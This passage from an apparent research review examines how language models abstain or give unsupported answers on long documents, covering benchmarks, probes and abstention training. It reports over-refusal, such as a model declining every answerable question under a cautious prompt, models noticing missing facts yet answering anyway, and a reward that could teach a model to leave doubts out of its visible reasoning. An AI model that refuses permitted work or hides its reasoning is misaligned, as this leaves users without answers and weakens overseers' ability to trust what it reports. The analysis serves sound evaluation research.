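| | cautious | 90 / 72 | 92 / 68 | 90 / 90 | 0.81 / 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175,000 | standard | 79 / 68 | 59 / 48 | 83 / 78 | 0.52 / 0.36 |
| | cautious | 79 / 67 | 58 / 48 | 82 / 77 | 0.51 / 0.35 |
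| DeepSeek V3.2, 128,000 | standard | 99 / 99 | 94 / 92 | 87 / 84 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| | cautious | 99 / 97 | 94 / 94 | 91 / 87 | 0.88 / 0.82 |

Gemini gave unsupported answers to about 14% of the questions about absent facts, regardless of the text's length. DeepSeek's scores changed only slightly. Claude got worse at both kinds of question at its maximum length, so a change in how readily it answered cannot alone explain the decline.

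GPT-5-mini's problem was instead with answerable questions. With the cautious prompt, it correctly answered an average of 94% of them at the nine shorter lengths and 70% at its maximum, while the share of questions about absent facts that it declined stayed at 90%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the lost answers to refusals. If they are right, added caution alone does not explain the results. Under the bell-curve assumption used above for PeerQA, a model that had only become cautious enough to refuse that many more answerable questions would also have declined about 99% of the questions about absent facts.

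These figures are less precise than they look. Each score at the maximum length comes from about 100 answers in only ten replies, because the model answered all 30 questions in each reply. One bad reply can ruin ten answers of each type. Also, the shorter texts were summaries of the novels, so they differed from the longer ones in more than length.

### What a cautionary instruction costs

The cautious prompt had almost no effect on Gemini or Claude. With it, DeepSeek declined to answer more of the questions about absent facts, an increase of 4.5 percentage points averaged over all lengths, and lost almost no correct answers.

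The number of correct answers GPT-5-mini lost with the cautious prompt depended on the length of the text. At the nine shorter lengths, the prompt reduced correct answers by an average of 0.7 per quiz and unsupported ones by 1.6. At 272,000 tokens, it reduced correct answers by 3.7 per quiz and unsupported ones by 1.7.

Whether the cautious prompt helps overall depends on how many of a user's questions are unanswerable. If a lost answer is as bad as an unsupported one, the prompt helped GPT-5-mini on the shorter texts only if more than about 18% of the questions were unanswerable, and at the maximum length only if more than about 52% were. A tenth of QASPER's questions are unanswerable, and with that mix the prompt would have lowered the total number of correct decisions in both cases.

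Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this drawback a "safety tax". They use "faithfulness masking" to mean a high score on absent facts that comes from refusing everything. In three quizzes that used the maximum length, the cautious prompt, and facts scattered or clustered in the text, GPT-5-mini got every question about absent facts right and every other question wrong.

The experiment can't show which words caused the effect, because the cautious prompt gave the model a way to decline, banned inferences beyond the text and told it not to make things up, all at once. The standard prompt did not mention declining. Moon's experiment with one added line suggests that the option to decline may explain most of GPT-5-mini's change. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that a milder warning would lose fewer correct answers and allow more unsupported ones, but they didn't test this.

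### Absent facts at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how 35 open models gave unsupported answers to questions about invented business documents. A program fills a database with people, properties and contracts, then uses templates to turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the database contains every fact in the documents, nobody has to read 200,000 tokens to confirm that an answer is missing. This avoids the annotator oversights that make the human-labelled tests hard to interpret.

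Some of the unanswerable questions are about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents. Others ask for an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. Roig calls the error rate on both kinds of question the fabrication rate.

The table shows the rates, in percent, for 12 of the models. Roig ran each model at four temperatures (settings that control how randomly it chooses words), and the table gives each model's lowest rate at each length. Ordinary users would probably see higher rates.

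| Model | 32k | 128k | 200k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | – |
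| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7 | 53.9 | – |

Roig concludes that fabrication "rises steeply with context length, nearly tripling at 128K". The near-tripling refers only to the best model, GLM 4.5, whose rate rose by 2 points. Among the 26 models tested at both 32k and 128k, the rate rose in 19 and fell in 7, and the median change was an increase of about 4 points. Between 128k and 200k, it rose in 9 of 11 models, by a median of 6 points. Fabrication therefore typically increases moderately with length, though in a few models it increases sharply.

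Another main finding is that no model stayed below 10% at 200k. But of the seven models below 10% at 32k, Roig tested only two at 200k, because the other five do not support texts that long.

Differences between models were much larger than the usual effect of length. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered about the same share of single-document questions correctly at 32k (91% and 90%), but GLM fabricated answers to 3% of the unanswerable questions and Llama to 50%. A Llama user would reduce fabrication far more by switching models than by shortening the documents.

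The smaller changes with length are uncertain. Judging from the published percentages, there were about 126 unanswerable questions at 32k and 180 at 128k, so a rate of 20% has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. Each length also had its own documents and questions, so if the 128k questions happened to be slightly harder, many models would have done worse on them regardless of length.

At 32k, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.4% of the time on one set of machines and 14.4% on another. That gap is eight times as large as the increase in the model's fabrication rate between 32k and 128k. Roig suspects that a different version of the serving software caused the gap.

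### Did the models only become readier to answer?

The 2026 paper lists accuracy on answerable questions for all models only at 32k. Roig (2025) used the same method with fewer questions and gives this accuracy at all three lengths in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. In the table, "right" is the percentage of single-document questions answered correctly, and "fabricated" is the percentage of unanswerable questions that received an answer.

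| Model | 32k, right / fabricated | 128k, right / fabricated | 200k, right / fabricated | Lowest J at each length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 96.7 / 2.1 | 94.8 / 7.9 | – | 0.95, 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.1 / 17.3 | 94.0 / 20.4 | – | 0.78, 0.74 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 91.4 / 19.9 | 94.0 / 9.6 | 88.8 / 15.2 | 0.72, 0.84, 0.74 |
| Qwen3 235B | 92.7 / 15.5 | 92.3 / 20.0 | 83.5 / 24.5 | 0.77, 0.72, 0.59 |
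| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 90.1 / 18.4 | 87.6 / 15.8 | 81.4 / 24.1 | 0.72, 0.72, 0.57 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.8 / 9.7 | 91.4 / 22.9 | 47.3 / 78.6 | 0.84, 0.69, −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.3 / 38.8 | 65.2 / 53.3 | – | 0.48, 0.12 |

The 32k figures come from a separate test with 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions in each of four sets, because the main 32k test had only about 11 unanswerable questions. The separate test is listed as 128k in the paper's text but as 32k in one of its tables. Its token total works out to about 27,500 per question, which fits 32k.

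GLM 4.6 clearly got worse at the task, with J falling from at least 0.84 at 32k to at most 0.21 at 200k. Its correct answers also fell by half, so it did not just become more likely to answer. Roig observed that, at 200k, 11.6% of its replies to questions spanning several documents ran on without ending, another sign of a general breakdown.

Most of the other changes were smaller but in the same direction. Between 128k and 200k, correct answers fell in all 11 models and fabrication rose in nine, though by half a point or less in two of those nine. Greater readiness to answer could explain the rise in fabrication but not the fall in correct answers. The scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals, so they don't show how much of the decline came from worse reading and how much from worse judgment about whether an answer was there.

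Qwen3 Next 80B appears to be an exception, since its fabrication rate halved between 32k and 128k. But the 128k test had only about 30 unanswerable questions, so chance or a different mix of questions could explain the drop. In the 2026 study, which used more questions, the model's rate rose slightly. DeepSeek V3.1's rate at 128k also differed between the studies. It was 20% in the 2025 study and 7% in the 2026 study.

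### The same questions with more of a patient's record

Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, asked models the same unanswerable questions with different amounts of text. They turned the hospital records of 385 patients into invented conversations between doctor and patient, and wrote 1,500 questions about laboratory results and drugs that the patient's record doesn't mention. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model declined to answer.

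| Text supplied | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 36 | 69 | 0 | 20 |
| Last visit | 88 | 90 | 99 | 93 |
| Five retrieved visits | 77 | 71 | 92 | 79 |
| Full record | 70 | 70 | 91 | 75 |
| Condensed table of every visit | 56 | 66 | 48 | 44 |

All four models declined fewer questions with the full record than with only the last visit, by an average of 16 points. The gap shrank to 9 points when Wang and colleagues used a more lenient scoring program that recognised wordier refusals, so the original strict scoring exaggerated the effect. The strict scoring probably also explains Haiku's score of zero without a record, since the researchers blame it for similar results on other tasks.

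These figures can't show that the longer record made the models worse at judging what it contains. The models gave the right value for 12% to 16% of the answerable questions about laboratory results when they had only the last visit, and for 78% to 84% when they had the full record. Most of those results came from earlier visits, so declining was usually the sensible response to any question when the models had only the last visit. Giving the models a single passage had the same effect in the LaRA rerun.

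The condensed table, which listed the data from every visit without the surrounding conversation, shows that shorter text can produce more unsupported answers. Compared with the full record, it raised accuracy on questions about laboratory results to between 89% and 92%, but all four models answered more of the unanswerable questions. If the laboratory questions are representative of all the answerable questions, Haiku's J fell from at least 0.72 to at most 0.48, and Sonnet's from at least 0.59 to at most 0.44.

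### Passages that resemble the question

Longer documents usually contain more passages that seem to answer a question but don't. A model may then answer with a figure for the wrong year, or with the pet deposit from another tenant's lease. If this is why length matters, adding similar documents should cause more wrong answers than adding unrelated text.

The two main experiments fit that prediction. In the 2025 version of Roig's test, the 32k collection had 10 leases and 44 sales reports, while the 200k collection had 60 and 381, all written from the same templates, and fabrication generally rose with length. Balzac's novels contain little that resembles the inserted facts, and Gemini and GPT-5-mini invented about as many answers at their maximum lengths as at shorter ones. ClinTraceBench's condensed table also fits, because it packs many dates and values into a small space. The LaRA rerun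 fits too, because 50 retrieved passages misled the closed models more often than the whole document did.

Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *U-NIAH*, tested the effect of similar passages directly by writing facts about an imaginary school of magic and surrounding them with text on related subjects that did not contain the right information. Filling the context with less relevant search results made answers worse, and one error pattern they identified was inventing facts when there was a lot of such text. However, the needed facts were always in the full text, so the experiment is better evidence about wrong answers than about abstention.

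ClinTraceBench provides some evidence against this explanation. Wang and colleagues examined unsupported answers based on the full record and found that the most common kind was invented values, at about 54%, not confusion between visits. Similar passages might still encourage a model to answer even when the answer doesn't come from them, but that is harder to test.

Roig's outputs could help settle whether similar passages cause the fabrication. If so, many of the fabricated answers should appear elsewhere in the same collection. Fabrication should also rise more on questions about missing details than on questions about people who appear nowhere, but the published rates combine the two. A better experiment would ask the same question with related text added and with an equal amount of unrelated text added.

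### Facts lost in the middle

Some models use information near the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on extraction questions dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the text, and Claude Haiku's accuracy on inference questions fell to nearly 50% when they were in the middle. Gemini and DeepSeek showed almost no such weakness.

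Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also spread ten separate facts through texts of the maximum length in nine different patterns. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini answered all ten extraction questions correctly when the facts were spread evenly or placed mostly near the two ends. It answered none correctly when the facts were packed tightly around the centre. The researchers call this "distributional collapse" and attribute it to the difficulty of combining scattered facts, but GPT-5-mini did best with scattered facts and worst with clustered ones. Its results look more like a difficulty with retrieving facts from the middle of the text.

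Claude's results fit their explanation better. At its maximum length, it answered 68% of the extraction questions when all the facts were in one paragraph and 30% when they were spread evenly. The evidence for either explanation is weak, because each pattern was tested with one quiz per prompt. The reported significance test (p = 0.00001) treats GPT-5-mini's ten answers as independent, although all ten came from a single reply.

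Weak attention to the middle of a document explains missed facts, and therefore false abstentions and some wrong answers. It doesn't explain why a model would invent an answer about something the text never mentions. When GPT-5-mini missed all the facts in the centre, it also declined all ten questions about facts that were absent from the text.

### Proving that something is absent

A model can answer many questions from one sentence, but it can be sure that an answer is missing only after checking the whole document. Adding text should therefore make unanswerable questions harder, even if the text is irrelevant.

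Gemini declined as many questions about absent facts at a million tokens as at shorter lengths, which counts against a strong version of this idea. The idea also doesn't predict which mistake a model will make. A model that has found nothing and can't verify that it has checked everything could decline just as easily as guess. GPT-3.5 declined far more PeerQA questions when it received the full paper, while several open models in LaRA declined fewer of the unanswerable questions.

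Akinrele and colleagues' tests on patient histories offer weak support. Given the full history, three small models correctly rejected 18% to 27% of the unanswerable questions about one hospital stay, but only 6% to 8% of those about several stays, which required more checking. However, the two groups of questions also differed in other ways, and the pattern reversed when GLM-4 was given only the latest part of the history. It then rejected 43% of the questions about several stays and 24% of those about one.

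Similar passages are the best-supported explanation for the extra unsupported answers, and models' weakness at using the middle of the text explains some of the missed facts. Neither explains why GLM 4.6 did fairly well at 128k tokens but very badly at 200k, or why Qwen3 Next 80B's performance dropped so little on the same documents. Those differences probably come from how developers trained the models to handle long texts. The newest model in any of these experiments is Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the leading models of late 2026 may fail at quite different lengths.

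## How models come to answer or decline: internal signals and training

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one, usually a likely one. A general-purpose model has no separate test of answerability unless someone adds one, unlike the trained readers of 2018, which had a "no answer" score. When someone asks how much pipe the water company will replace in 2026, a reply beginning "The report does not give" competes for probability with "41 kilometres" and every other plausible answer.

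Even when a model answers a question, declining is often among its most probable replies. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, used beam search, which develops several replies in parallel and normally returns the most probable one. They counted a question as declined if any of the replies declined it. With three replies, this raised the F1 of Flan-UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, from 50.1 to 65.4 on the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, while its score on answerable questions did not change. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the share of all questions handled correctly rose by only 0.7 points, when such a large rise in F1 should have raised it by about 8.

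### Reading answerability from hidden states

A model processes text in layers, and after each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads some property from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

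Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. If such a simple classifier works, the hidden states for answerable and unanswerable questions must already differ in a consistent way. That doesn't prove the model uses the difference when it generates a response.

Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each of three datasets. Each question came with one or a few paragraphs of text. The probes read the last layer at the first token of the reply. The team also compared an ordinary prompt with one that hinted that the model could decline. The table gives F1 on unanswerable questions across three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters. The first column gives the score for declining every question, calculated from the size of each class.

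| Dataset | Always declining | Model, no hint | Model, with hint | Probe, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 67 | 37–46 | 85–92 | 83–90 |
| Natural Questions | 82 | 6–22 | 84–86 | 86–87 |
| MuSiQue | 57 | 7–17 | 54–75 | 76–78 |

The probes did far better than the models did without a hint. But on Natural Questions, 69% of the test questions were unanswerable, so the probes beat a program that always declines by only 4 or 5 points. Kirichenko and colleagues later left this version of Natural Questions out of AbstentionBench because they found many of its queries were answerable without the text. The results on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are better evidence that the models' hidden states reflect answerability.

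Adding the hint barely changed the probes' scores, except for one model on MuSiQue. The hidden states therefore distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well with either prompt, and the hint mainly made the models more likely to decline. It also lowered their scores on answerable questions by about 8% on average. Cautionary instructions had a similar effect in the long-text experiments. MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, was the only dataset where the probes detected many unanswerable questions that the models still answered when given the hint.

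To test whether Flan-UL2 uses this signal, Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from the model's hidden state at the start of the reply, so that no linear probe could recover answerability. They changed the rest of the state as little as possible. F1 on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The published scores imply that the model declined about 33% of those questions before the change and 18% after it. The signal therefore affects what the model writes, but the model still declined some questions without it, perhaps because it also holds the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell too, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure probably removed more than answerability.

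### A direction that can be read or pushed

A probe trained on one dataset may learn that dataset's quirks. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) therefore used a simpler method with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a direction. The further a question's hidden state lies along this direction, the more likely the question is to be unanswerable.

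On the dataset used for training, an ordinary probe identified about 87% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 82% to 84% for the direction. On other datasets, the probe's recall fell by an average of 30 points and the direction's by 7. The direction still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and most of its loss came from differences between datasets in the best threshold. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using some labelled questions from the new dataset, the direction performed within about 3 points of one derived from that dataset.

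When the direction was added to their hidden states at the strongest setting, the models declined 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones, giving a Youden's J of 0.02. With the direction subtracted, they declined 19.4% and 2.0%, for a J of 0.17. Reading the direction gave a J of roughly 0.65 on the same kinds of question. Adding the direction therefore changes how readily a model declines, but at full strength it nearly eliminates the model's ability to tell the questions apart. The direction is more useful for improving abstention when it is used as a detector.

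Lavi and colleagues inspected 100 of the detector's errors on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions and found that 26 came from wrong labels. Of the 25 errors on Natural Questions items labelled unanswerable, 11 came from wrong labels. Scores for probes, directions and the models themselves are therefore probably somewhat too low.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a reward reinforces the successful attempts. AbstentionBench suggests that the extra reasoning usually doesn't help a model detect missing information.

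The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including QASPER with its full papers. The questions cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer has changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as any response that refrains from answering directly, including admitting ignorance, adding a caveat, or answering only part of the question. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

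One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models' recall on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average, and it fell even on mathematics. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. In a separate comparison of checkpoints from one model's training, the final stage of reinforcement learning also reduced abstention.

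The method may explain part of the drop. Under the broad definition, models get credit for caveats, which a reasoning model may include in its reasoning but omit from its short final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also forced models to give a final answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, when some might not yet have reached a conclusion. But Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They compared ordinary and reasoning versions of six models, and the reasoning versions were much worse at declining relative to their accuracy on answerable questions.

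Lower recall could mean that a model is worse at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, or only that it is more willing to answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports figures for two DeepSeek models that suggest the second explanation. DeepSeek-V3 declined 58.4% of the unanswerable questions and 10.9% of the answerable ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, declined 52.2% and 8.5%. Under the bell-curve assumption used above for PeerQA, the distance *d* between the two classes is 1.4 for both models. Qwen3.6 27B showed much the same pattern in the edited-passage experiments.

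### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chain of thought and then gave a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this failure in five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a number, and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

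The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing fact and solved the problem, which Liu and colleagues call a hallucinated answer. At other times they showed "cognitive fixation", rereading the problem and trying new approaches until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. The second failure was more common in the three models with published percentages. R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined 16.9% of the unsolvable problems, invented an answer to 27.8% and never finished the other 55.3%. Tests that record only whether a model answered or declined have no category for these unfinished replies.

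Liu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the models detect that information is missing. First, they interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. Second, they asked why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave the right reason. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because repeated interruptions give a model many chances to decline, and the second question reveals that the problem is unanswerable.

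Second, they trained linear probes on hidden states from the reasoning. The probes' accuracy on unseen test questions rose as the reasoning went on and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. The probes may partly have detected doubts the model had already written. Even so, the result shows that information about solvability was available before the model gave its answer.

Their remedy runs the probe on the hidden states after each segment of reasoning. If the probability that the problem is unsolvable passes a threshold, the program cuts the reasoning short and inserts an instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if any step depends on missing information. The table shows the effect on 284 unsolvable and 284 solvable problems. The last two columns give the highest J consistent with the scores before the remedy and the lowest J consistent with those after it.

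| Model | Unsolvable, declined | Solvable, right | Highest J before | Lowest J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% | 0.54 | 0.43 |

J must have risen for the first three models and may have risen for the other two. But greater readiness to decline can also raise J, and Liu and colleagues don't report false abstentions. If R1-Distill-Llama-8B went from declining 1% of solvable problems to declining 14%, its *d* would not have changed. Its accuracy could still have stayed almost level if most of the newly declined problems were ones it would have got wrong.

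The best sign of real improvement is the comparison between the probe and other triggers for the same instruction. When each interim answer of "I don't know" triggered the instruction, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B declined 42% of the unsolvable problems and solved 66.8% of the solvable ones. When the probe triggered it, the model declined 74% and solved 67.3%, so the probe was evidently a better guide to when to intervene than the model's own interim answers.

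Tsvilodub and colleagues later tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and got a much worse result. With the method, the abstention score was 79.2%, compared with 79.4% without it, and the model declined to answer a third of the answerable questions. Their prompt already told the model to stop as soon as it detected missing information, so the inserted instruction added less. The method may therefore help mainly when the original prompt is weak.

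### How much of the failure is a failure to act?

If models usually noticed that information was missing but answered anyway, the solution would be to make them decline when they noticed. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured noticing and declining separately in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They used a language model to judge whether the tested model's reasoning recognised that information was missing, then checked whether that model declined to answer.

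Gu and colleagues first trained two models with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with missing premises. Training raised the share of unanswerable problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking declined from 21.1% to 63.6%, and the trained model recognised the missing premise in 77.8%. Assuming it recognised the gap every time it declined, it missed the gap in 22% of the problems and noticed it but answered anyway in 14%. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the figures are 35% and 12%. Gu and colleagues emphasise the failure to act on a recognised gap, but after this training, failure to notice the gap was the larger problem in both models.

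The Judge-Then-Solve method adds a separate test of whether a problem is answerable, which general-purpose models lack. Before solving a problem, the model must check what the context provides and write "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop and decline. The reward adds a point for a final reply that matches the verdict and deducts a point for declining a solvable problem.

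With this training, the models declined nearly every time they had recognised a gap. This doesn't by itself make their judgements about which problems are unanswerable more accurate, because a model that labelled every problem "unanswerable" would also act on its judgement every time.

### Abstain-R1: rewarding a useful refusal

Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The reward for each reply, apart from a point for correct formatting, was as follows.

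| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| answerable | right answer | 1 |
| answerable | wrong answer | 0 |
| answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | 1 |
| unanswerable | "I don't know", without it | 0.3 |
| unanswerable | any answer | 0 |

When a question is answerable, the reward is higher for a wrong answer than for declining, the reverse of the penalties for errors described earlier. A model that is unsure of its arithmetic should therefore still answer, and it should decline only if it doubts that the question has an answer. The reward thus separates two kinds of uncertainty that most tests combine.

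Liang and colleagues tested several variants on about 2,900 questions, mostly from parts of AbstentionBench, and report both error rates. The figures below are percentages, except for *d*, which is calculated from the first two columns.

| Version | Unanswerable, declined | False abstentions | Answerable, right | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 | −0.4 |
| Original, five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 23.2 | 50.4 | 1.0 |
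| Worked examples only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 55.4 | 1.0 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 | 1.3 |
| No deduction for false abstention | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 12.5 | 53.3 | 1.5 |
| Worked examples for all the training data | 78.4 | 24.1 | 47.1 | 1.5 |

Training cut unsupported answers from 90.6% to 31.9%, while false abstentions rose by less than 2 points. If the model had only become more willing to decline, false abstentions would have risen much more, so training did improve its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But the baseline exaggerates the gain. The original model declined more answerable questions than unanswerable ones, which suggests that it had not understood the task. Adding five examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the improvement without any training.

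The variant without the deduction declined more often, by 14 points on unanswerable questions and 16 points on answerable ones, but *d* stayed at 1.3. The deduction therefore changed the model's readiness to decline and had no visible effect on how well it told the two kinds of question apart.

Two variants separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than Abstain-R1, although Liang and colleagues prefer Abstain-R1 for its overall balance. The version trained only by reinforcement learning wrongly abstained far less often, but it correctly explained what was missing in only 8.5% of the unanswerable cases, compared with 55.1% for Abstain-R1. So the worked examples mainly taught the model to explain its refusals, which is useful because a user can check a refusal that comes with a reason.

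The improvement was smaller on Abstain-QA, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues did not use in training. The model declined 40.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%, while false abstentions rose from 15.3% to 16.8%, so *d* increased from 0.5 to 0.7. Some of the gain carried over to the new benchmark, but much of it seems to be tied to questions like those used in training.

### Rewarding efficient reasoning

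Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their working and then continued regardless. Their reward, called SURE, makes the extra working costly:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has *n* sentences, and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information. If no sentence mentions any, the last term is zero. For example, a model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and then correctly abstains receives 0.95 if its reasoning ends at sentence 11 and 0.63 if it ends at sentence 40.

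The reward formula could train a model to leave its doubts out of its reasoning. A model that gives an unsupported answer after 40 sentences earns 0.13 if it mentioned the gap in sentence 10 and 0.5 if it never mentioned it. Tsvilodub and colleagues saw no general delay in the appearance of doubts, but it would also be useful to know how often the trained models gave an unsupported answer without expressing any doubt.

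The training data came from AbstentionBench and a set of school mathematics problems, and about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. Across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, recall on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 points according to the paper's main text, but by 14.7 according to its abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

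The reported false abstention figures cover only one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and only after training, when it declined 18.4% of the answerable questions in a sample from the same source as its training data. Without a rate from before training, we can't tell whether the model got better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The accuracy scores don't show this either, because the possible ranges of J before and after training overlap.

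It is also doubtful that the efficiency term improved abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correctness alone. On most of the AbstentionBench tasks, the 4B models' recall rose from 69% to 85% with that simpler reward and to 77% with SURE. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 72% to 69% with the simpler reward and stayed at 72% with SURE, which also shortened the reasoning far more. Most of the gain in recall probably came from training on unanswerable questions, which was common to both rewards.

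One set of results also casts doubt on how well SURE preserves accuracy. On school mathematics, the three 4B models solved 92% to 95% of the answerable problems early in SURE training but only 72% to 76% at the end. Meanwhile, recall on unanswerable problems rose by about 5 points in two models and fell by 4 in the third. Unless something else changed between the two evaluations, stopping training early would have been better.

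### From short prompts to long documents

Most of this work uses short prompts. Slobodkin and colleagues used paragraphs, Liu and colleagues used mathematics problems a few sentences long, and Tsvilodub and colleagues left out questions longer than 2,048 tokens. The main tests of selective generation also used retrieved passages.

A few studies include longer texts. AbstentionBench includes QASPER's full papers, but its main conclusions come from averages over many datasets. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* used QASPER prompts of up to about 30,000 tokens. Dasigi and colleagues also used whole papers for the evidence training that helped their model with unanswerable questions, but it was a much weaker kind of model than those in use now.

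There are good reasons to doubt that the short-prompt results carry over to long documents. A reader can tell within a few sentences that a mathematics problem is missing a number, but has to check all 30 pages of the water company's report to know that it lacks the answer. A probe also reads only the model's hidden states. If the model overlooks page 19, those states may look the same as when the answer is missing, and a system that relies on the probe would then confidently decline a question that the report answers.

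Even if the signal survives in long texts, it may need a different threshold. Lavi and colleagues had to reset theirs for each new dataset, and going from one paragraph to 30 pages could easily shift it as much. Researchers could check by putting the same paragraph and question into longer and longer documents and applying a probe trained on the paragraph alone. If the probe's scores still separate answerable from unanswerable questions and only the best threshold moves, a small set of labelled long documents would be enough to correct it. If the scores no longer separate them, the signal has been lost and changing the threshold won't recover it.
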